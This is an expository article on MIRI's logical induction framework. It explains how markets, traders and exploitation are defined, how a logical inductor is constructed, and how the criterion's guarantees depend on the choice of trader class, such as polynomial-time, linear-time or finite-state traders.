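# How the logical induction criterion depends on which traders it guards against

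## Logical induction and the traders it must withstand

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it gets more time to think. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on mathematical statements. Their logical induction criterion requires that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time, a standard notion of feasible computation, can make unlimited profit from those prices while running only a limited risk. They could have chosen a different class of strategies, and the theory's guarantees about a reasoner depend on that choice.

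### Uncertainty about what one could work out

A person who knows what program a computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, and looking at the coin would settle this uncertainty. Or the person may have all the information needed but not have done the calculation, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and only thinking or computing can settle it.

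Probability theory handles the first kind well but does not allow the second. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2 implies φ" is a theorem. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" shows that φ must have probability 0. A person who has not computed the digit and gives φ one chance in ten, which seems sensible, therefore violates these laws. Obeying them would require logical omniscience, which is knowledge of everything that follows from the axioms.

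Garrabrant and colleagues trace this complaint back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Several later proposals suspend the offending law until someone has proved that A implies B. That removes the contradiction but gives no guidance on what the probability should be before the proof is found, and a reasoner with limited time is usually in that position.

### Markets, proofs and plausible worlds

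In this theory, a market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one per day. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The price is also the reasoner's probability for φ, so if Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner gives φ a 75% chance on day n. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and on that day the reasoner must buy or sell such shares at 75 cents each whenever anyone asks.

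Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column at a time with her opinions of the sentences. Writing these down separates what she already believes from what she could work out with more effort. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of several dozen ones is.

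The reasoner receives settled facts from a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs more proved sentences each day. Formally, it is a growing sequence of finite sets, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Such a process eventually outputs every theorem, but slowly. The reasoner's task is to get the prices right well before then.

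Most bets are therefore open on any given day, and the theory uses plausible worlds to value them in the meantime. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything announced so far. The set of these worlds is written PC(Dₙ). The requirement is deliberately weak. Neither "the digit is a 7" nor "the digit is a 3" is written as the negation of the other, so a plausible world can make both true until the process announces that they exclude each other. Even "1+1=2" may be false in a plausible world on the first day. No plausible world can make both φ and "not φ" true. A reasoner can check this kind of consistency for finitely many sentences by running through the possible combinations of true and false, but no program can check full logical consistency in general.

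### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a strategy that, for each day n, outputs buy and sell orders depending continuously on the prices up to that day. With Tₙ for the whole order of day n, the general form is

Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for one share bought at the day's price, and each ξ is the number of shares, with a negative number for a sale. The ξ's may be formulas in the prices. One of the paper's examples is a trader that doesn't need to know what φ is about. It compares the price of φ with that of its double negation, "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive, in an amount equal to the difference in price. If φ is priced at 40 cents and its double negation at 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of the double negation for 5. The two holdings cancel in every plausible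 world, which leaves a profit of one cent.

"Continuously" means that a very small change in the prices changes the orders only slightly. The condition is needed because of self-reference. A rich enough language contains, for each day n, a liar sentence that is true exactly when its own market price on day n is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents the sentence is therefore underpriced, and at 50 cents or more it is false and overpriced. If a trader could switch from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and constructing a market depends on finding such prices.

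Now for exploitation. After day n a trader has some cash, possibly a debt, and some shares. In a world W each share is worth a dollar or nothing, so the trader's net worth there is a definite number, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). A trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

is bounded below but not above. In words, there is some fixed sum that the trader never stands to lose more than, on any day and in any world plausible on that day, and there is no such ceiling on what it stands to gain.

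The paper illustrates this with a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process outputs "1+1=2" on day 20.

| Day | Total paid (dollars) | Net worth if "1+1=2" is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 19 | 9.50 | +9.50 | −9.50 |
| 20 | 10 | +10 | no longer plausible |
| 100 | 50 | +50 | no longer plausible |
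| 1,000 | 500 | +500 | no longer plausible |

Up to day 19, the sentence might be false, and the trader's position could be worth as little as −$9.50. From day 20 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each further purchase is certain to gain 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its worst case stays at −$9.50 while its gains have no limit.

Small changes to the example show what counts as exploitation. If the market raises its price to a full dollar on day 1,000, the trader's gain stops at 499.50 dollars, so the trader does not exploit the market. The definition therefore allows a market to be badly wrong for any finite number of days. If instead the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, the trader's possible losses keep growing along with its possible gains, so again it does not exploit the market.

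The gains need not be certain, though. Suppose that the price of a sentence falls towards zero and the process never refutes it. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5, and so on. It spends at most a dollar in total but keeps accumulating shares, so its net worth grows without bound in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This trader exploits the market even though the process may never output anything that makes its shares pay.

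A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never settles individually. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who spends five dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, when neither sentence is provable but "φ or ψ" is. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two batches is worth ten dollars in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least five. *Market Logic I*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that bets on combinations like this push prices towards the ordinary laws of probability. If S costs 50 cents and "not S" costs 45, traders can buy the pair for 95 cents, knowing it will be worth a dollar, and keep buying until the two prices add up to a dollar. Prices therefore have to obey these laws eventually, but not from the start, which would require omniscience.

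A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader ("efficiently computable" in the paper's terms) exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The wording has barely changed in ten years. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for working mathematicians, describes the condition as the absence of a polynomial-time trader who makes unbounded profit at bounded risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their method sets each day's prices against a growing mixture of traders.

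### What polynomial time allows

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on input n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 40. The usual contrast is with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ.

| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the whole n² column takes well under a thousandth of a second. The exponential procedure takes about a millionth of a second at n = 10, thirteen days at n = 50, and some forty trillion years at n = 100. But polynomial procedures are not always fast. The function n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial, and it exceeds 2ⁿ from n = 2 until n is nearly 1,000. The distinction between polynomial and exponential is about what happens as n grows without limit.

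A polynomial-time trader is one whose orders for day n can be computed in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. Complexity theorists more often measure time against the number of digits in the input, which would give a trader on day 1,000,000 a time limit polynomial in 7. Here the limit is polynomial in 1,000,000, so a trader gets more computing time every day. The limit covers writing the orders as formulas in the prices, but not finding the prices, which is the market's job. The definition requires the market to be computable but sets no limit on its running time. "Logical Induction" calls the running time of logical inductors "abysmal".

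The logical induction criterion limits the traders so that a reasoner who is not omniscient can satisfy it. The criterion descends from Dutch book arguments, which count a person's probabilities as irrational if someone can construct a set of bets that the person would accept and is sure to lose. Those arguments put no limit on the bookmaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats Ellery Eells's observation that, in the classical version, a bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the other party does not to construct such bets. Any reasoner short of omniscience therefore fails the classical test.

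### The choice of trader class

*Logical Induction* gives an informal argument for the criterion. If a polynomial-time method can identify a pattern among mathematical truths, and the prices never come to reflect that pattern, a trader can use the method to make unlimited profit. A logical inductor allows no polynomial-time trader to do that, so its prices must come to reflect the pattern.

One of the theorems that support this concerns timely learning, which means pricing the nth sentence of a sequence by day n with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. A sequence of theorems may be easy to write down but hard to prove, so that the deductive process needs 1 day for the first, 10 for the second, 100 for the third, and a billion for the tenth. Yet if a polynomial-time program can write the sequence out, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. If no method with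 computing time comparable to the market's own can predict the digits of pi better than chance, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" on day n tends to 10%, the answer that probability theory ruled out.

Each of these guarantees involves a limit on computing time, but the framework doesn't depend on one particular limit. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses polynomial time because it has some convenient closure properties, but says the framework is "not wedded to this definition". Stricter limits, such as order n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and looser limits would give smarter ones that run slower. The paper also says the framework would work "just as well" with traders limited to linear time, where the number of steps grows only in proportion to n, although the resulting market would lack some of the desirable properties. The 2017 version calls polynomial time "not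 crucial to the definition".

A market's trader class is the set of traders it must withstand. In its general form, the logical induction criterion requires that no trader in class C exploits the market, and the paper takes C to be the polynomial-time traders. Suppose a market loses without limit to a trader whose orders take n³ steps to compute, but not to any trader that needs at most n² steps. Under the paper's definition, it is not a logical inductor. If C were limited to n² steps, which Garrabrant and colleagues would find just as workable, the same market would pass with the same prices. They believe that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning", but since whether a market passes can depend on whether C stops at n² or n³, it is unclear what passing shows about the reasoner that sets the prices.

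## How a market is built against a chosen class of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor with an algorithm that takes a deductive process and a list of traders and produces prices that no trader on the list can exploit. They use the polynomial-time limit only to draw up the list. The definition of a trader also includes limits unrelated to running time, such as how sharply an order may change in response to a price, and at least one of these is harder to drop than the polynomial-time limit.

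### Listing the traders

The algorithm needs a single program that lists all the polynomial-time traders one after another. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the listing program cannot work by checking every program and keeping those that do.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the standard trick of listing all pairs (M, f), where M is a program and f is a polynomial, and turning each pair into a trader. On day n, the trader runs M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M finishes in time and its output is a valid order for day n, the trader places that order. Otherwise it places no order that day.

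The cutoff ensures that every trader on this list runs in polynomial time. The list also includes every polynomial-time trader, because each one's program is paired somewhere with a polynomial large enough that it always finishes before the cutoff. For example, a program that needs exactly n³ steps on day n runs out of time and makes no trades from day 2 onwards if it is paired with n², but it trades as intended if it is paired with n³, n³ + 5 or 2n⁴. The list therefore contains many copies of the same trader and some versions that get cut off, but these extra entries are harmless.

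### Pooling the traders

The next step is to combine the traders on the list into one large trader, the trading firm, which should exploit a market whenever any trader on the list does. Adding up their orders would not be enough, because one trader's losses could cancel another's gains.

The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If the trader's net worth fell to −b or lower on some earlier day, in any world that was plausible on that day, it may not trade any more. Otherwise the algorithm looks at each world W that is plausible today and in which today's order would lose money, and works out

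(b + net worth so far in W) / (today's loss in W).

If the smallest of these ratios is below 1, the algorithm multiplies the order by it. Suppose a trader with a budget of ten dollars is down six in some plausible world, and today's order would lose another eight there. It has four dollars left, so the ratio is 4/8, and if no other world gives a smaller ratio, the algorithm halves the order. The trader is then down exactly ten dollars in that world. The next day's check uses the original orders, which would have put the trader down fourteen, so the algorithm allows it no further orders.

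A trader that exploits the market never stands to lose more than some fixed sum, and a budget larger than this sum never affects it. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget is enough, so the firm includes a copy of every trader with every budget: one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm's order is the weighted sum

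Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · (order of trader k with budget b on day n).

The weights keep the firm's risk finite. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm as a whole can lose at most

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · b = (Σₖ 2^(−k)) · (Σ_b b · 2^(−b)) = 1 · 2 = 2 dollars.

But they don't stop the firm from making unlimited gains. If one copy's gains are unlimited, so is any fixed fraction of them, and the other copies together can lose at most two dollars. So if any trader on the list exploits a market, the firm exploits it too.

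A program must also be able to write down the firm's order, so trader k joins only on day k. It misses out on no more than the fixed amount it might have made before then. That leaves finitely many traders on any one day, but still infinitely many budgets for each. The algorithm can compute a size above which a budget exceeds anything the trader could have lost so far. All copies of the trader with larger budgets place the same order, so the algorithm adds up their weights.

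### Finding the prices

The firm's order for day n is a formula in that day's prices, and the algorithm has to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

It helps to begin with a firm that has only two traders and one sentence. At price p, the first trader buys 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/4. The second buys 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/8. A negative number means a sale. The firm's order is

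(0.9 − p)/4 + (0.3 − p)/8,

and this is zero at p = 0.7. At 70 cents the first trader's weighted order is to buy a twentieth of a share, the second's is to sell a twentieth, and the firm as a whole does nothing. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, 90% and 30%, in which the first counts twice as much.

It is less obvious that such prices exist when there are many sentences and orders depend on many prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts the price of each sentence by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, then replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. They admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but the rule is a continuous function that maps a cube (with one dimension for each sentence in the firm's order) to itself. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that every such function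 leaves at least one point unchanged.

At such a point, the firm can't profit in any world. If the firm doesn't trade a sentence, the sentence's price needs no adjustment. If the firm buys it, the price must already be a dollar, because otherwise it would have moved, and a share bought for a dollar never makes a profit. If the firm sells it, the price must already be zero, so the firm receives nothing for a share that may cost it a dollar.

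Brouwer's theorem proves that the fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, so the algorithm tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds one at which the firm's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. Such a list exists near the fixed point because the firm's gains vary continuously with the prices. Over all days, the firm then gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes the result as prices within 2^(−n) of a dollar wherever the firm buys, and within 2^(−n) of zero wherever it sells. That is slightly too strong, because the search only limits the firm's total gain on day n, and a tiny purchase at a middling price can also stay within that limit.

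No trader on the list can exploit these prices. If one did, the firm would exploit them too, which is impossible because the firm never gains more than a dollar.

The same inequalities show how weak the protection is on any given day. The firm gains less than one dollar, and its other copies lose at most two, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the first trader on the list, with a budget of one dollar, the limit is 12 dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of ten dollars, it is about 3.9 × 10³³ dollars. A trader's position on the list therefore greatly affects how long the market can keep making the mistake that trader profits from, although the logical induction criterion does not depend on that position. Listing the same class in a different order will generally produce a different logical inductor.

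### What the proof needs from the list

Only the first step depends on the traders being polynomial-time. If the time limits in the pairs have the form c·n² or c·2ⁿ (exponential time) instead, the same algorithm produces a market that no trader with a limit of that form can exploit. The proof only requires a program that takes k and n, always finishes, and returns a valid order for trader k on day n. No such program exists for the class of all computable traders, because every computable list of programs that always finish leaves some of them out. The firm need not belong to the class, so the class doesn't have to be closed under the firm's budgeting and adding.

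Garrabrant and colleagues describe the requirements in similarly general terms, as a method for enumerating traders and another for enumerating provable sentences. A larger class does require more computation, since on day n the algorithm must run the first n traders on the list up to their time limits before searching for prices. But the existence proof gives no reason to choose polynomial time over a lower or higher limit.

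### Why orders must be continuous

The proof relies on the continuity of the orders, both for Brouwer's theorem and for the search. The liar sentence, which is true only if its own price is below 50 cents, shows that no proof could do without this continuity. The diagonal lemma, a standard technique from Gödel's work on incompleteness, guarantees that any language able to describe computations contains such sentences.

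A trader gains at least 50 cents at any price if it buys one share of the day's liar sentence when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The adjustment rule raises every price below 50 cents to a dollar and lowers every other price to zero, so it leaves no price unchanged. If the trader also waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it never risks more than 50 cents, and it exploits every possible market.

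A stricter time limit would not exclude this trader, because its orders take almost no time to write down. No market can guard against a class that contains it, even if every other trader in the class can compute very little. The definition has to exclude it by limiting the kind of order a trader may place.

The continuity condition does so while limiting the other traders only slightly. A trader can replace a jump with a ramp, changing its order gradually over a small range of prices. The table compares the trader just described with one whose ramp runs from 49 to 51 cents.

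| Price of the liar sentence | Order with a jump (shares) | Order with a ramp (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.49 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.495 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.505 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.51 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.60 | −1 | −1 |

The trader with the ramp orders nothing at exactly 50 cents, so the market can set that price or one extremely close to it. At 49.99 cents the trader would buy a hundredth of a share and gain half a cent. As the days pass, the algorithm has to set prices closer and closer to 50 cents to keep the firm's gains below 2^(−n).

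A trader may narrow its ramp from day to day but never replace it with a jump. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this as access to prices with finite precision, so some price differences are always too small to affect the trader's trades. They often explain a theorem by describing a trader that jumps, then use one with ramps in the full proof.

*Logical Induction* also proves that a logical inductor's price for the liar sentence of day n tends to 50 cents. If the sentence instead states that its price is below 80 cents, the price tends to 80. If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader with a ramp between 79 and 80 cents could buy each one and make unlimited profit. In the long run the price must come so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on. The price also fits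 as a probability, because the proportion of these sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again.

### What traders can read

Under the definition, a trader's program receives only the day number as input. Its orders can refer to prices, but it is not given the deductive process's output. Since the process is computable, the trader can run it as far as its time limit allows.

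To limit their risk, many traders need to track which of their earlier bets the deductive process has settled. For example, one trader that Garrabrant and colleagues construct buys sentences from a sequence whenever they are underpriced, but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Computing what the process had announced by day m may take far longer than polynomial time in m, so the trader waits until it has enough steps to finish. On day n, it spends n steps on each day m up to n, checking whether the announcements up to day m settle a given bet. If the check for day 20 takes a million steps, the trader gets the result on day 1,000,000. The wait delays its profits but doesn't limit them, and the definition of exploitation requires unlimited profits without setting a deadline for them.

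This solution fails if no program can run the deductive process, for example because the process also reports coin tosses or sensor readings. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such processes, although they remark that one could build a logical inductor with a source of randomness by adding one random bit a day.

A natural way to include them is to give each trader everything the process has announced up to the day before. The trader needs time to read the announcements, so its time limit is polynomial in the sum of n and their total length. The construction still works, with this sum replacing n in the cutoff.

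Which traders count as polynomial-time now depends on how much the process announces. If it reports one sensor reading a day, the announcements up to day n are only slightly longer than n, so a limit polynomial in their length is also polynomial in n. If it announces 2ⁿ sentences on day n, the limit is polynomial in 2ⁿ, so a trader that takes 8ⁿ steps, the cube of 2ⁿ, still counts as polynomial-time. Such a trader could exploit a market that withstands every trader whose running time is polynomial in n.

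### Other forms of trade

An order can be defined in many ways. In the original definition, the number of shares is a formula built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by anything that is at least 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They need the formulas to be continuous, short enough to write down in the time available, and varied enough to pick out many kinds of mistake. They mention that one could allow more formulas or fewer, such as only those whose graphs consist of flat pieces.

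One could even let traders come closer to a jump by allowing them to name a range of acceptable orders at certain prices. At exactly 50 cents, the trader who bets on liar sentences would then accept anything from buying one share to selling one share, and the market could set the order to zero.

In another variation, traders never see the prices and can only draw samples based on them. If the price of a sentence is 0.7, each sample comes out "true" with probability 70% and "false" with probability 30%. The market must be one that these traders exploit with probability zero. Because the samples are random, a trader's average trade varies continuously with the prices, without a separate rule requiring it. Suppose a trader draws one sample of the liar sentence, buys a share if it is "false" and sells one if it is "true". At price p it buys with probability 1 − p and sells with probability p,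 so on average it buys 1 − 2p shares. This number changes smoothly with the price and is zero at a price of 0.5. A trader can make the change steeper by taking more samples, but no finite number of samples turns it into a jump.

Bounded oracle induction, a later variant of the theory, gives randomness a larger role. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that themselves consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it avoid contradiction in cases like the liar sentence.

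A trader in this variant spreads one dollar over the possible worlds. If the true world is x, the trader receives the amount it placed on x divided by the market's probability for x. If the market gives a sentence a probability of 25%, a trader that spreads its dollar over only the worlds where the sentence is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities, receives four dollars if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Buying four shares at 25 cents each would give the same payoff.

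The trader class consists of all traders that finish within f(t) steps on day t, where f is a single function fixed in advance. None of them can exploit the market, and f may grow exponentially or faster. The form of the bets also affects which traders are in the class. A trader here can lose at most a dollar a day, which excludes some traders that the original definition allows. But by choosing its bet at random, it can in effect place an order with too many terms for a polynomial-time trader to write down. The proposal includes the conjecture that each kind of market can be exploited by some trader of the other kind, even with polynomial time limits on both sides. If the conjecture is right, a standard that rules out exploitation by any polynomial-time trader must also specify what counts as a trade.

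### The class inside every market that withstands it

The algorithm puts all the traders of a class into one market and obtains prices that none of them can exploit. In one sense, there is no very different way to arrive at such prices. John Wentworth argues in the online essay *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that any prices a class of traders cannot exploit are the prices of some market that contains the whole class.

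The proof begins with a single trader T and a sequence of prices that T doesn't exploit. It then adds a second trader M that sells whatever T buys and buys whatever T sells. Their orders cancel at the given prices, so a market consisting of T and M can have those prices.

Without budgets, the argument would prove too much, because M could cancel T's orders even at prices that T exploits. With a budget, M can't always do this. M loses whatever T gains, so if T's gains are unlimited, M eventually uses up any budget it started with and has to stop, leaving nothing to balance T's orders. If T doesn't exploit the prices, its gains have a ceiling once it has a budget of its own, and M can continue for ever if its budget is above that ceiling.

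For a whole class, M takes the other side of the sum of all the traders' orders. Wentworth's condition is that the traders' budgets add up to a finite total. This limits their combined losses, but the argument needs a limit on their combined gains. Each trader's gains are limited, but the limits might grow so quickly along the list that the weighted gains have no finite total. Choosing the weights to suit the prices fixes this. If the kth trader's gains stay below Gₖ dollars, a weight of 2^(−k)/(1 + Gₖ) keeps the total weighted gains below one dollar. Every trader still has some stake in the market, though it may be far smaller than in the original algorithm.

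If M only cancels the other orders, the market clears at any prices, not just the given ones. M can easily close this second gap by also buying any sentence priced below its given price and selling any priced above it. These extra orders are zero at the given prices.

None of this depends on the traders running in polynomial time, so the result holds for any class that a program can list. The reasoner also doesn't have to simulate a market, and its prices may come from a program that works in a different way. The theorem is only that a market containing the class would have produced the same prices.

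Only M is still free to vary. It need not belong to the class, and it can run as slowly and use as much information as the program that set the prices. Suppose that no trader with a running-time limit of order n³ can exploit a reasoner's prices. The theorem shows that a market made up of traders with a limit of order n², together with a suitable M, has the same prices. M must then supply whatever the prices reflect that the n² traders are too slow to find. Withstanding a class therefore sets a minimum on what the prices take into account, and two markets that meet this minimum can still differ greatly in how much more information their prices reflect.

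## Why polynomial time, and what weaker traders would give

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for its closure properties. A class is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member, as adding whole numbers always gives a whole number. The operations that matter for a time limit are skipping ahead in a sequence and repeating the work of earlier days. A polynomial-time program that does either still runs in polynomial time, but a program with a fixed limit such as n² steps may exceed it.

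### What the closure properties do

The pace of one sentence a day in the definition of timely learning is arbitrary, and a stricter definition could require the right price for sentence 2n or sentence n² by day n. Suppose a program takes n² steps to write the nth sentence of a sequence of theorems. It then takes (2n)² = 4n² steps to write sentence 2n, and (n²)² = n⁴ steps to write sentence n². Both are polynomials in n, so polynomial-time programs can also generate the sequence of sentences 2, 4, 6, … and the sequence of sentences 1, 4, 9, ….

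The theorem on timely learning applies to these sequences too, so a logical inductor's price for sentence n² on day n must also tend to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the same is true of sentence 10n³ + 3. They conclude that changing which sentence one checks on which day doesn't matter, as long as the change is polynomial. They also prove that the prices stay accurate, in that the largest error in the price of sentence n on any day from n onwards shrinks to zero as n grows.

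Now suppose that traders may take only some fixed multiple of n² steps on day n. They can still reach sentence 2n, which takes 4n² steps, but not sentence n², which takes n⁴. On day 1,000, the program needs a million steps for sentence 1,000, four million for sentence 2,000 and a trillion for sentence 1,000,000. The pace of one sentence a day therefore affects what these traders can bet on.

Repeating earlier work causes a similar problem. A trader's program starts from scratch each day. If today's order depends on what the trader already owns, the program has to work out all the earlier orders again. When the order for day n takes n² steps, doing this for every day up to n takes

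1² + 2² + … + n² ≈ n³/3

steps. On day 1,000 that is about 334 million steps instead of one million. The total is still polynomial, but it exceeds any fixed multiple of n² once n is large enough.

As a result, under a fixed limit, traders can write out some sequences that the market does not provably learn. To profit from badly priced theorems without taking unlimited risks, a trader must keep track of its earlier bets, so it must write out all the earlier sentences. With a limit of order n², it can do this if sentence n takes about n steps to write, but not if it takes about n² steps. Polynomial time avoids this problem, and the theorem has a simple form: a logical inductor learns any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out.

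### How much time the proofs need

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their basic theorems by describing a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property. The running times of these traders therefore give some idea of how much of the theory would still hold under a stricter limit on running time.

The traders that need the least computation are those in the proof of limit coherence, the theorem that prices obey the laws of probability in the long run. Suppose the deductive process has announced that φ and ψ exclude each other. The price of "φ or ψ" should then equal the price of φ plus the price of ψ. If it stays five cents below that sum, a trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains five cents a day. Only the day number changes in its order, so writing the order for day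 n takes about log n steps, roughly the number of digits in n. The trader also has to know when to start, but the starting day is a single number that its program can contain.

This proof assumes that each price converges, and proving this requires a slower trader. Suppose the price of φ keeps swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader can buy low and sell high, but if it buys ten shares in one dip, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after, its possible losses have no limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share, and the size of each order depends on how much of a share it already has. That holding depends on all the earlier prices, so the order for day n is a chain of 3n + 2 short definitions. Most of them contain a day number, so the whole order is about n log n symbols long. This is slightly more than a linear limit allows, but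 well within a limit of n².

Much of limit coherence would hold even if prices never settled. A trader could place the order for φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" only on days when the three prices are inconsistent by more than a cent, and profit each time. Any market that traders with a limit of order log n cannot exploit must therefore eventually make the three prices consistent, even if none of them ever settles.

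The trader that takes the most computing time in these proofs is the one for non-dogmatism, the theorem that the price of a sentence doesn't tend to zero unless the process can refute it. This trader buys another share each time the price halves. Garrabrant and colleagues give the time needed to write its order on day n as n³ log n, because the formula tracks up to n different purchases over up to n days. On day 2²⁰ (a little over a million), that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps.

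A trader that trades only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would also work, and would need much less computation. By day 2²⁰ it has had 21 trading days instead of about a million, and the same kind of formula takes roughly 20³ × 20 = 160,000 steps. If the price tends to zero, it also tends to zero on these days, so the trader still makes all its purchases eventually. Non-dogmatism therefore still holds under a linear limit, although the original proof does not. The same change does not work for the trader that profits from swings, because the price could stay steady on those days and swing in between.

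The trader for timely learning can also be made to run in fewer steps. It has to find out which of its bets the process has settled, and the check that Garrabrant and colleagues describe takes about n² steps per bet, or n³ for up to n earlier bets. The trader could instead spend a total of n steps a day on its bets, checking them in turn. It would detect each settlement later, but this only delays its profits. It must still write out its earlier sentences and orders, which takes only about n log n steps if the sentences are short and easy to write.

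| Property of the market | Steps on day n for the original trader | Steps on day n for a cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of related sentences come into line | log n | not needed |
| Each price settles down | about n log n | no obvious candidate |
| The price of an unrefuted sentence doesn't tend to zero | n³ log n | about (log n)⁴ |
| Timely learning of theorems that are easy to write | n² for each earlier bet | about n log n |

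Garrabrant and colleagues don't list which properties a market would lack if it guarded only against linear-time traders. Their proofs can't settle this, because they chose the traders for ease of proof, not speed. Even if a trader in a proof is too slow for some limit, a faster one may work in its place. To show that guarding against a weaker class doesn't guarantee a property, one needs a market that lacks the property but that no trader in the class can exploit. Such a market is known for a very weak class.

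### Traders with finite memory

Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, is formed by writing the positive whole numbers in order after the decimal point. Suppose that on each day n a market prices each of the ten sentences "the nth digit is 0" through "the nth digit is 9" at ten cents, and the deductive process proves which one is true the next day.

The traders in this example are finite-state gamblers, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the digits one at a time and change state after each. A gambler's state determines the proportion of its money it stakes on each possible next digit. In the version that Bienvenu, Gimbert and Pulari (2025) describe in *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata*, the gambler starts with one dollar, and each digit multiplies its money by some factor. The factors for the ten possible next digits must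 average 1, which makes the bets fair when the price of a bet that pays a dollar on any one digit is ten cents. The gambler wins if its money eventually exceeds every limit.

A sequence of digits is normal if all blocks of the same length appear equally often, so each digit appears a tenth of the time and each pair a hundredth. Champernowne's sequence is normal. In 1972, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm proved that a sequence is normal if and only if no finite-state gambler wins by betting on it. *Computing Absolutely Normal Numbers in Nearly Linear Time* (2016) summarizes this result by calling normality the finite-state case of randomness.

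An example shows why the gambler loses. Suppose it stakes a tenth of its money on the digit 7 every day. At ten cents a share, its money is multiplied by 1.9 when a 7 comes up and by 0.9 when it doesn't. In ten typical days there is one 7, and

1.9 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74,

so the gambler loses about a quarter of its money. After a hundred days it has about five cents left of its dollar.

Waiting for certain blocks of digits before betting would not help a finite-state gambler. Agafonov proved in 1968 that if a finite-state machine picks infinitely many digits out of a normal sequence, those digits also form a normal sequence. In each state where the gambler bets, the ten digits therefore still come up equally often in the long run. The factors average 1, so unless they are all equal, their logarithms average less than 0 and the gambler's money shrinks. According to *A Markov-Chain Characterization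 of Finite-State Dimension and a Generalization of Agafonov's Theorem* (2025), Schnorr and Stimm showed that it shrinks exponentially fast.

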